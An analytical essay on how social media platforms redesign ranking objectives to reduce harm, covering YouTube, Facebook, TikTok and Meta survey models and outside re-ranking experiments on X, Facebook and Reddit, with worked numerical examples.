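score = relevance − α × vulnerability × risk + β × vulnerability × comfort

All the quantities run from 0 to 1, and the score cannot fall below zero. "Comfort" is what the researchers call an item's therapeutic value. Their main test set α and β both to 0.2. With those settings, a bleak film with relevance 0.90, risk 0.8 and comfort 0.2 would rank above a gentle comedy with relevance 0.75, risk 0.1 and comfort 0.8 for a user with a vulnerability of 0. For a user with a vulnerability of 1, the comedy would rank first, because the bleak film's score would fall to 0.78 and the comedy's would rise to 0.89.

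In a simulation with film ratings, harmful titles made up 9.2% of the top ten recommendations for users with no vulnerability, and none once vulnerability reached 0.56. At maximum vulnerability, a standard measure of ranking accuracy fell from 0.220 to 0.150. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues consider this loss of nearly a third acceptable.

The simulation shows that the formula ranks films according to its inputs. A language model rated each film's risk and comfort from its title, genres and synopsis, and the researchers used the same ratings both to rank the films and to judge the result. They also set the users' vulnerability themselves. A real platform would have to infer from people's behaviour that they might be suicidal. This raises the same privacy objection as inferring an eating disorder, and a wrong inference could leave someone without protection.

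### Penalties when tastes change

A recommender that plans ahead can also get more reward by changing what its users like. In a small simulation, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) found that the system learned to profile users, polarise them, and then recommend content that matched their new preferences. A crude policy that did not rely on polarising users got similar rewards, but repeated training kept producing the manipulative policy.

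Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show how a penalty can fail if it takes preferences as fixed. In their model, the platform has removed every harmful item, but a user who ignores the recommendations may find harmful material elsewhere. Let c be the probability that the user clicks on a recommendation, and h the probability that a user who doesn't will choose something harmful. The probability of harm is then (1 − c)h. Subtracting λ times this from the click rate gives:

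c − λ(1 − c)h = (1 + λh)c − λh

If h is fixed, the expression is largest when c is largest, whatever the value of λ. The ranking that gets the most clicks therefore scores highest, however heavy the platform makes the penalty.

But h may depend on what the platform recommends. Suppose a user clicks on dark thrillers 60% of the time and on comedies 55% of the time, and that h is initially 0.1. The thrillers get more clicks and appear less likely to lead to harm, with a probability of 0.040 against 0.045. Now suppose that a long run of thrillers raises h to 0.3, while a run of comedies lowers it to 0.05. The probability of harm becomes 0.12 for thrillers and 0.0225 for comedies, and the formula ranks the comedies higher for any λ above about 0.51.

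Updating the user's profile regularly does not solve this. A platform that starts with thrillers would find h at 0.3, treat that value as fixed, and choose thrillers again because they still get more clicks. Chee and colleagues prove that alternating between choosing a ranking and updating preferences can give results arbitrarily far from the best. Their algorithm calculates how each change in the ranking would shift the user's settled tastes and accounts for that when choosing.

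They tested it on real film ratings combined with simulated changes in taste, counting a film as harmful if IMDb rated it "severe" in any of five categories, such as violence or profanity. For science fiction, their algorithm had a lower probability of harm than the alternating method (0.037 versus 0.055) and a higher click rate (0.81 versus 0.74). For fantasy, it did not reduce harm and got slightly fewer clicks. The simulated users followed the same model of changing tastes that the algorithm assumed, so these results are probably close to the best it could do.

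The proof that a penalty has no effect depends on the assumption that harmful items never appear on the platform. With the four videos, a penalty does change the ranking, because the outrage clip and the rumour are among the candidates. Even so, a penalty based only on the immediate risk of a harmless-looking video still does not account for any harm the video does by gradually changing what the user wants.

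Temporary penalties have a related weakness. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) examines systems that suppress a kind of content when signs of harm appear, such as users leaving, and then let the penalty fade. These systems can amplify the same content again when similar circumstances return. Giving the recommender a memory of past events did not prevent this in the researchers' tests. They propose keeping a lasting record of the harm in the part of the platform that distributes exposure. When they switched that mechanism off, the amplification came back.

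## Changing what the ranking rewards

The video service with four candidates could change the quantity it ranks by instead of limiting or penalising harm. It could multiply each video's predicted minutes by the probability that the user would call the video worthwhile.

| Video | Predicted minutes | Probability of "worthwhile" | Minutes × probability | Probability of a bad experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
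| Comedy | 5 | 0.70 | 3.50 | 0.02 |
| Tutorial | 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.01 |
| Outrage clip | 7 | 0.35 | 2.45 | 0.12 |
| Rumour | 6 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.10 |

The comedy and the tutorial now take the two slots. Expected viewing time falls from 13 minutes to 9, but the screen's total for the second-to-last column rises from 4.25 to 6.7. The mean probability of a bad experience falls from 0.11 to 0.015, even though the formula doesn't use it. This is because, in this example, the videos that users value least are also the most likely to harm them.

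The gain also depends on how well the service can predict what users will call worthwhile. A model with little information predicts a value close to the average for every video, which is about 0.54 here. If its predictions moved only a fifth of the way from that average to each video's actual value, it would predict 0.59 for the tutorial and 0.50 for the outrage clip. The outrage clip and the rumour would then take both slots again. The comedy and the tutorial take them only if the predictions move more than about two-thirds of the way.

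### YouTube's successive objectives

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks, whether or not viewers found what they wanted. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube gives the example of a viewer looking for footage of a Wimbledon match who clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and finds only fans talking about the match in their bedrooms.

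In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that increased the total time a viewer spent watching, including time on whatever they watched next. Views, its previous metric, immediately fell by 20%. But YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* reported that total viewing time rose at once and kept rising, and Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's later statement that retention also rose in the long run.

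YouTube inferred from the extra viewing that people were happier with what they found. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, moreish videos also lengthen sessions, so more viewing may not mean happier viewers. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company thought the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By the time of the announcement, some creators were already making their videos shorter and others longer in the hope of ranking higher under the new system, and YouTube told them that neither would necessarily work.

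The next objective was "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as valued only if they give four or five. This is close to the product in the table above. A model predicts the ratings of everyone who was not asked, and YouTube checks its predictions against some real answers kept out of the training data.

YouTube acknowledges that viewers can be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it added judgements that do not depend on the viewer. It demoted sensational tabloid-style videos in 2015 and began to demote "borderline" ones in 2019. Human evaluators assess whether a video is, for example, misleading or potentially harmful, and a model extends their judgements to the whole site. In the United States, watch time from recommendations of borderline videos on channels the viewer did not subscribe to fell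 by 70%. This figure excludes views that come from subscriptions, searches and links.

YouTube also says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than others. But the average is the wrong test, because a recommender picks from the most engaging videos, and a few gripping conspiracy videos could be among them even if thousands of others are dull.

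Cristos Goodrow, who helped build the recommender, has given two accounts of how the tabloid demotion affected viewing. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues cite, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and passed the comparison group by three months. In the 2021 version, watch time increased by 0.5% over two and a half months. Both can be true if viewing dipped and then climbed. A steady climb between the two figures would have returned it to its old level after about seven weeks. The repeated 0.5% might also mean that one account is a garbled version of the other.

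YouTube now tells creators that its system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Its help page lists viewing habits, likes, "not interested" feedback and survey responses among the signals. According to YouTube's *Recommendations*, the system also considers a channel's reputation and uses external evaluators, and it favours high-quality sources on subjects such as news, medicine and personal finance. Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director, told PPC Land, a marketing news site, that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". Using several metrics is sensible, but YouTube says that the importance of each signal varies from viewer to viewer and that it follows no set formula, so nobody outside the company can tell how much satisfaction counts when it conflicts with watch time.

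### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's best-known redesign was meant to fix a similar problem. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (December 2017) said the company was working to make the service "more about social interaction and less about spending time". The ranking it introduced in 2018 favoured posts likely to produce "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

The formula still counted engagement. It shifted weight towards comments, reactions and reshares, on the theory that these showed people interacting rather than scrolling passively. But a quarrel under a political post also produces comments, and people reshare things that infuriate them. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* recounts an early example from the online publisher BuzzFeed, whose article "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying"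 drew tens of thousands of comments and shares, while its pieces on news, self-care and animals got fewer interactions.

Facebook's own staff saw the same thing on a larger scale. The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal memos in which a team of data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". They found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and concluded that the ranking's heavy weight on reshared material amplified angry voices. Publishers and political parties were turning their posts towards outrage because it worked. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

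A Facebook spokesperson replied that partisan divisions were older than the company, and that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. The first point is true but doesn't answer the memos, which were about what the formula added to those divisions. Facebook had tested the second claim.

Facebook's survey of 100,000 people, a sample few researchers could match, found little or none of the benefit the company had hoped for. It found no effect on general well-being, and the share of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction was only 0.5% higher than in a holdback group (for example, 20.1% rather than 20%). Questions about whether the feed was relevant and showed people who mattered to the user showed changes that were barely significant or not significant.

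A holdback group could not have revealed the main harm described in the memos, because its members saw the angrier posts too. The best evidence of that harm is what publishers and political parties told Facebook.

Facebook's change of objective had little effect because it replaced one set of easily counted actions with another. Under the new ranking, someone who writes a furious comment helps a post more than someone who reads and enjoys it. YouTube's first change, from clicks to watch time, had the same limitation, but it meant that a viewer who abandoned a misleading video after ten seconds no longer helped it.

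### Correcting the weights

In 2021 Facebook stopped giving political posts any credit for predicted comments or shares, parts of the formula that had caused trouble. Two other platforms at the workshop that led to Cunningham and colleagues' paper said they ranked political and health-related posts differently from other posts.

Under X's weights, the political jibe scored 0.248 and the holiday photo 0.168. If the platform ignored replies and copied links for political posts, the jibe would get 0.025 for likes and lose 0.117 for reports, a total of −0.092. The photo would keep its score and rank first. The remedy works only on posts that a classifier recognises as political, so a spiteful post about a celebrity would still gain as much from replies. Cunningham and colleagues cite the decision but no test of its effects.

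Facebook also reduced the weight on the angry reaction, an emoji response to a post. In an outside analysis of Mexican front-page news articles on Facebook in 2021, a rise of two standard deviations in angry, sad, "love" or "wow" reactions was associated with 10% to 21% more reshares, and anger had the strongest link. A formula that rewards both angry reactions and reshares may therefore reward an infuriating article twice. This is a correlation, and important news can provoke both responses regardless of how it is ranked.

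Removing a weight takes away a reason to promote a post but does not identify better posts. In 2020 Facebook tried adding a prediction of whether users would say a political post was worth their time, as a positive signal in ranking those posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

This is a useful result for such a simple change, but it covers only two weeks of political posts on one platform and leaves 88% of the misinformation views in place. It also seems to conflict with a separate essay on engagement ranking by Tom Cunningham, the workshop paper's lead author and a former Facebook employee. He writes that answers to such questions usually correlate highly with engagement, and that people often call misinformation "informative" and worth their time. The two findings may both be true if misinformation does fairly well on the survey but even better on predicted comments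 and shares, since giving the survey more weight would then push it down. In that case, the size of the gain depends on how bad the old formula was, and a platform that has already removed the weights on predicted comments and shares should expect a reduction of less than 12%.

Facebook's model of negative feedback made viral inflammatory content less common. It also increased users' ratings of whether posts helped them understand political issues by 3.9%. The model was trained on dismissals, not on those ratings, so the increase is less likely to come from gaming a metric.

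### TikTok's and Meta's survey models

More recent redesigns put predicted survey answers into the ranking for all videos. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe TikTok's version. TikTok shows some users one of two short surveys in the feed. One asks whether they liked a video. The other asks whether it is suitable for the platform, and users who object can give a reason, such as that it was sexual, hateful or violent. A model predicts the answers for other users and videos, and the ranking adds them to the existing score:

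final score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ + other scores

Each p is the predicted probability of one survey answer, and each w is its weight. The "other scores" are the usual predictions of likes, follows and so on, so the new signals adjust the old objective rather than replacing it.

Yu and colleagues also correct for people who ignore surveys. Suppose TikTok asks 1,000 keen users and 1,000 reluctant ones about a video. 20% of the keen users answer, and 5% of those who answer call the video inappropriate. Only 2% of the reluctant users answer, and 15% of those who answer call it inappropriate. That gives 13 objections in 220 answers, or 5.9%. If each answer from a keen user counts five times and each answer from a reluctant user 50 times, the two groups have equal weight and the estimate rises to 10%. The correction works if reluctant users who answer resemble those who don't, which nobody can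 observe directly.

After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the rate at which surveyed users called videos inappropriate by 2.06%. All three reductions are small. The first two are more persuasive because people report and dislike videos unprompted.

In 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, which ranks short videos on Facebook Reels. Each day Meta asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale of 1 to 5. It converts the answers into yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. Most of that model's inputs come from the main ranking system, including its existing predictions of what users will do. Meta then gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and moves down those with a low one.

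Meta's engineering blog compares the model with the rule of thumb it replaced:

| Measure | Old rule | UTIS model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all videos judged correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that the model found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the evaluation matched the user's interests, or about 393 in every 1,000. The old rule would have found 178 of those 393 and wrongly included 191 other videos, while the new model would have found 260 and wrongly included 151. Always predicting "no match" would have been right for about 61% of videos, more often than the old rule was. UTIS is an improvement, but more than a third of the videos it identifies as matches don't match the user's interests.

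In tests with over 10 million users, the ranking with UTIS produced 5.4% more high survey ratings and 6.84% fewer low ones. Total engagement rose 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure.

A second Meta study, *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the obvious explanation for that improvement. It compared three survey questions about videos, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers, from users in 18 countries. The study predicted whether a user would return the next day, first from engagement and background data alone and then with one survey answer added. Without a survey answer, 78.0% of predictions were right. Adding the answer on whether the video matched the user's interests raised this to 78.2%, and adding the answer on whether it was "worth your time" left it at 78.0%. Neither was a significant improvement. Adding the answer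 on how likely users were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen raised accuracy to 83.0%.

This doesn't refute Meta's claim for UTIS. A ranking can bring users back through hundreds of slightly better videos even if their opinion of one video doesn't predict what they do the next day. The strong result for the third question may also partly reflect users' habits, since someone who opens the app every day will tend to say they are likely to return, whatever they have just watched. The researchers included 28 days of past engagement in their predictions, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

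They then used the third question to rank videos in a large feed, raising a video if its predicted probability of a positive answer exceeded 0.76 and lowering it if the probability was below 0.38. The table shows the result of their 14-day test alongside the two other systems.

| System | Signs of bad experiences | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's survey model | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% | Long-term retention +0.01%, from one refinement of the model |
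| Meta's UTIS | Low survey ratings −6.84%, rule violations −0.34% | Engagement +5.2%, retention up by an unstated amount |
| Meta's intent-to-return model | Reported content −1.36%, "not interested" −2.6% | Sessions per user +0.03% |

Bakhshi and colleagues label their changes both as per cent and as percentage points. Per cent is more plausible, because users report so few videos.

All three systems reduced at least some signs of bad experiences without a visible loss of use. How much each one changes the objective depends on its weights, which neither company gives. For example, if the four videos are ranked by predicted minutes plus 3 times the probability of "worthwhile", the comedy replaces the rumour but the outrage clip stays on top. The tutorial overtakes the outrage clip only when the multiplier passes about 6.7.

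Engagement still seems to dominate the ranking of Facebook Reels. Of the ten significant predictions that Meta listed for Reels in June 2026, eight concern watching, clicking, liking or moving on to the next video. The other two are whether the user will hide the video and whether they will ask to see less like it. The list covers only "some" of the predictions, so Meta may well use the survey model without listing it.

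### Interest and harm

In Meta's results for UTIS, low ratings fell by 6.84% and high ratings rose by 5.4%, but violations of the platform's rules fell by only 0.34%. Matching people's interests better barely reduced rule-breaking content, the measure most relevant to harm.

That is to be expected, because the question is about fit, and harmful material can fit a person's interests very well. Suppose the user has an eating disorder and the service's candidates include a fifth video, a clip about extreme dieting. The models predict 6 minutes of viewing, a probability of 0.75 that the user will call it worthwhile and a probability of 0.10 that it will cause a bad experience. Its score is 4.5, which puts it at the top of the screen. In a feed ranked by minutes alone, it would have tied with the rumour for second place. The mean probability of a bad experience still falls, from 0.11 to 0.06,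 because the comedy replaces the outrage clip. But the redesigned formula is certain to show this user the dieting clip, which the old one might have left out.

The intent-to-return question has a different bias. It asks users to predict whether they will come back, which is what the company wants, so a platform that ranks by the answers is still optimising for its own goal, with better information. Users may intend to return for content they will later regret.

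TikTok's inappropriateness survey comes closer to measuring harm because it asks about specific faults, but viewers can only report what they notice and object to. A person who believes in a false cure will not call the video misleading, and people who enjoy insults aimed at their opponents will not ask to see fewer of them. In the Twitter audit, attacks on the other side remained about as common when posts were ranked by what participants said they wanted to see. For false information in particular, it seems necessary to have outsiders judge the videos, as YouTube does, though someone must then decide what counts as false.

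A platform that redesigns its objective around satisfaction or interest should therefore measure harm separately and keep a guardrail on it. Otherwise it will not notice when a change raises satisfaction or interest but also increases harm.

### Short-run cost and long-run retention

Advocates of redesign often argue that platforms will eventually recover its cost, because users who get better content will stay longer. If that were always true, most of the conflict between profit and users' welfare would come from platforms mistakenly judging profit over too short a period.

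Evidence from YouTube and Facebook supports the idea that ranking for quality can reduce engagement at first but increase it in the long run. YouTube's views fell by 20% when it switched to ranking by watch time, and its watch time fell by 0.5% in the first weeks after it demoted tabloid content, but YouTube reported long-run gains from both changes. Facebook tested the reverse by removing some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after one month but were less active than other users after two years. The random assignment makes this comparison strong.

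The biggest effects came when Facebook switched off the ranking terms that demoted clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. Both disappoint almost everyone who clicks on them. After following many misleading headlines, a user may start to ignore all links or open the app less often, and either response takes time to develop.

Hostile or sexual content may not work this way, since users often get what they expected from it. Cunningham separates low-quality content, such as scams and misleading headlines, from what he calls sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. He says platforms have usually found that demoting low-quality content raises long-term retention, while demoting sensitive content often lowers it. He also says content moderation often makes up about 5% of a platform's total costs, while the effects of sensitive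 content on retention are typically 0.1% or less. Companies evidently spend that money for other reasons, including pressure from advertisers, regulators and app stores, and their own sense of duty.

Most of the experiments behind this distinction are private, so it rests largely on one insider's judgement. The public evidence is at least consistent with it. Facebook users spent 9.2% less time on the site when a browser extension hid toxic posts for six weeks. Cunningham was sceptical of an earlier version of that study, which estimated a much larger effect, because he suspected that selective dropout had biased the result. When Facebook itself demoted posts that users would call "bad for the world", sessions fell, and the company chose a weaker version without waiting to see whether they would recover.

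The gains from the newer survey models are also very small. TikTok measured the 0.01% increase in long-term retention by switching off a change to the model's design for some users and comparing them with the rest. The value of using surveys at all could be larger. On a platform with 100 million daily users, 0.01% is about 10,000 people, which a company would welcome, but it could not offset a loss of even 0.1%. The estimated increase in sessions from the intent-to-return model is 0.030 ± 0.026, so the true increase could be close to zero. Bakhshi and colleagues say that two weeks of data cannot establish long-run value.

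Companies also choose what to publish. They are probably more likely to write an engineering post about a redesign that improved both satisfaction and retention than about one that users liked but that reduced the audience by half a per cent. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues in 2024 that some of their survey models were associated with higher long-term retention and others were not, depending on how the question was worded and how they measured retention.

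Tests on individual users miss two further effects, which have opposite implications for ranking. When someone comments on a friend's post, the friend benefits too, so a redesign that reduces comments can harm a platform more than the test shows. Cunningham says companies will therefore generally accept slightly lower measured retention to keep engagement. The second effect is that ranking original work above copies encourages good creators to stay. He thinks Facebook lost many of its best creators to Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok partly because it let copied material spread, a loss that no comparison between two groups of Facebook users would have revealed.

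A team planning a redesign should judge the result according to the kind of harm it wants to reduce. An early fall in use is a poor reason to stop a test that removes clickbait, so the team should plan to run the test for at least three months and keep a holdback for longer. Reducing abuse may lower use permanently, and the platform has to decide how much of that loss to accept. If a company requires retention to recover before it keeps any change, it will keep the changes that remove clickbait but abandon many that reduce abuse.

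## Independent experiments with other ranking goals

Facebook, YouTube and TikTok chose the goals of their own redesigns, but outside researchers can test other goals by reordering a real feed inside the user's browser, without the platform's help. Two large experiments have used this method to test whether a different ranking can make people less hostile towards their political opponents.

### Re-ranking a feed from outside

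When someone opens X on a desktop computer, the page requests a batch of posts from X's servers. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can intercept the batch before the page displays it. The extension sends the posts to the researchers' own server, which scores them and returns them in a new order. The page then displays them as though X had chosen that order. The extension that hid toxic posts could only remove posts, but later ones can also move posts up or insert posts from elsewhere.

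The extension must not affect people's behaviour except by changing the order of their feeds. If only the treated users had to wait for the server, for example, slow loading might make them use the site less. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) therefore sent the control group's feeds through the same server, left their order unchanged, and returned every feed after the same half-second. They also introduced the delay gradually over the first two weeks so that people would not uninstall the extension.

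These extensions can rearrange only posts that the platform has already selected or that the researchers supply, and they do not work in phone apps. Within those limits, many people could use the method. Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* reports that one team has released its code for free. An expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that journalists and public authorities could use it to audit platforms.

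### Demoting hostile posts on X

That code comes from an experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) had already tested the idea on a fixed set of posts. People showed less partisan animosity after seeing a feed that demoted or removed anti-democratic posts than after seeing an engagement-ranked feed, but warning labels on such posts backfired among conservatives.

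The field experiment took place in July and August 2024, during the American election campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. All of them used X on a desktop computer, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. A large language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the treatment began.

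After three days without changes, the researchers altered the treated participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts so far down that participants would have to scroll a lot to reach them. In the other, with 529 people, they took hostile posts from other participants' feeds and inserted ones that suited the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group. Every measure in the table except exposure uses a scale from 0 to 100.

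| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Each result for warmth the day after is fragile on its own, because both 95% confidence intervals almost reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the first and −4.79 to −0.17 for the second). The results are more convincing together, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Most participants (74.2%) said the extension had not affected their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

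Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. This fairly conveys the shift's size, but the American trend has lasted for decades, and the researchers followed participants for one day after the experiment ended. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by then. Beckwith also notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasts.

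The loss in engagement is uncertain. The 2024 preprint found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect was probably small. But according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, participants with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the preprint, treated participants also liked a smaller share of posts (4.15%, against 4.96% in the control group). With only a few hundred people in each group, the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a loss large enough to matter to X.

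The experiment's result is compatible with the null result of the 2020 election study on Meta's platforms, although the Spanish commentary says the two appear to contradict each other. A chronological feed reorders all posts and can still contain many hostile ones, whereas this experiment removed nearly all of one kind of post from view.

### What bridging means

A feed ranked by what users say they want can still contain many attacks on their opponents. Bridging avoids this by favouring items that people on both sides of a divide, such as left and right, approve of.

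| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Total approvals | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jibe at a right-wing politician | 80% | 5% | 575 | 5% |
| Report on local flood defences | 50% | 50% | 500 | 50% |

The jibe wins on total approvals, but the report wins easily if the platform ranks by the lower of the two rates. More votes from the left cannot help the jibe, since its score is its approval rate on the right.

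Community Notes, the system through which X's users add fact-checking notes to posts, works on the same principle. X shows a note widely only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The system infers who usually disagrees from their ratings of earlier notes, so X does not need to ask raters about their politics. According to Stray and colleagues, Meta has also used this kind of approval as a signal for ranking comments.

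Bridging measures whether both sides accept an item, not whether it is true. An accurate report of a politician's corruption might get the same votes as the jibe. As a result, some correct fact-checking notes never appear. In a feed, the harm could be greater, because a bridging ranking might bury important news that embarrasses one side.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is much the larger of the two experiments. Stray and colleagues held a competition for alternative rankings, which a panel of academics judged, and added two of their own. They then randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to one of five rankers or a control group. The extension changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. These were the five rankers:

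- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that a set of classifiers rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same but also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with posts in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
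- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model thought both average Republicans and average Democrats would value.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to each user's interests.

The second ranker scored each item by its average on the good qualities, minus half its score for manipulative language and half its score for toxicity. Suppose a well-argued but contemptuous post averages 0.6 on the good qualities and scores 0.5 for both manipulative language and toxicity. The first ranker would give it 0.6 and place it above a friendly but unremarkable post with 0.4. The second would give it 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.1 and place it below.

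Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD on an index that combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends in it. On the 100-point warmth scale, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other narrowed by about 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. The fall in the index was significant at the 5% level, but the narrowing of the gap only at the 10% level. People seemed to feel slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change alone was significant.

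Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. News knowledge did not improve even among people who received extra news. They report a rise of 1.7 points in general trust on a 100-point scale, but their questionnaire puts "most people can be trusted" at zero, so this is a rise in trust only if they reversed the scale for the analysis.

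An index of users' experiences, based on the Neely Center's questions, worsened by 0.038 SD. The researchers describe this in the abstract as an increase in negative experiences, but the index also includes questions about learning something useful and connecting with others, so people may instead have had fewer good experiences. The evidence that experience got worse (p of about 0.002, as implied by the published estimates) is stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell (about 0.02). The researchers had planned to test ten outcomes, and under a strict correction for that number, only the worse experience would remain significant.

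The table gives the results for each ranker. An asterisk marks a difference from the control group that is significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
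| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Add News reduced polarisation the most but made experiences worse. Challenging Stereotypes worsened experiences similarly, without a significant benefit. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and surprising opinions may be unpleasant, or that the rankers displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. The second explanation doesn't fit well, because Add News removed no posts, while Diverse Approval replaced many without a significant effect on experience.

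The best candidate for a platform is the ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. It reduced polarisation without a significant loss in experience. However, the 95% confidence interval for experience is about −0.05 to +0.02 SD, so a loss as large as the average across all rankers is still possible. The results also don't establish that demoting toxic posts caused the reduction in polarisation, because this ranker's effect did not differ significantly from that of Uprank Bridging.

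The study is a weaker test of bridging in the strict sense than the rankers' names suggest. The two Uprank Bridging rankers scored the language of a post and did not check whether both sides approved of it. Diverse Approval was meant to favour posts that both sides approved of, but it relied on a language model's guesses, which the researchers did not systematically validate, so its weak result may reflect poor guesses. A platform could do better by using the approvals that users on each side have already given.

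### Engagement and social benefit

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about six minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit in the browsers that the researchers could monitor, so the changes amount to roughly 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. The drop on Facebook was somewhat smaller than when an extension hid toxic posts.

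These figures are supposed to cover all five rankers, but they almost exactly match the separate estimates for the two Uprank Bridging rankers. The likely reason is that the statistical model compares people only with others who started on the same date, and the control group started on the same date as those two rankers. Averaging the five separate estimates, weighted by the number of users, gives a smaller change on every platform: a fall of 0.29 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.11 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.13 on X.

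Stray and colleagues conclude that engagement and social benefit need not conflict on every platform. If a platform had already found the best ranking for time spent, changing it for another purpose would reduce that time. X evidently had not, since three of the rankers appear to have increased time there and a fourth may have done so. People whose feeds used either of the two Uprank Bridging rankers also liked, shared and commented more on X, so they were probably not just scrolling for longer in search of something to read.

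But the study does not show that X could reduce polarisation while also getting users to spend more time on it. Each participant's ranker ran on all three platforms, so the fall in polarisation might have come from changes to Facebook and the extra time from changes to X. Excluding X users from the analysis left it unclear which platform mattered most. The fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the treatment began, but it stayed at 0.027 SD when they excluded only the heavier users.

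For Facebook, the results suggest a conflict between reducing polarisation and maintaining time spent. Four of the five rankers seem to have reduced time there, and the exception, Diverse Approval, had little effect on polarisation. A company as concerned about losing sessions as Facebook was would probably reject most of these rankers. Time spent is an imperfect guide to revenue and retention, but a company would need strong evidence from those measures to ignore a 7% fall in it.

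### How far the results extend

The researchers could change only a small part of what participants saw. About half of the participants said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media, mostly where the extension didn't work. A platform that also changed its phone app might have a larger effect. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which a typical treatment against partisan hostility narrows the gap by 5.4 points. Most such treatments happen only once and their effects may not last, whereas a platform can keep using a new ranking indefinitely.

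However, the participants were unusual. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people to find those who qualified and would keep the extension for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates in the treatment and control groups, so the comparison between groups is probably sound. But the participants were volunteers using desktop computers in one country around an election, and other users may respond differently.

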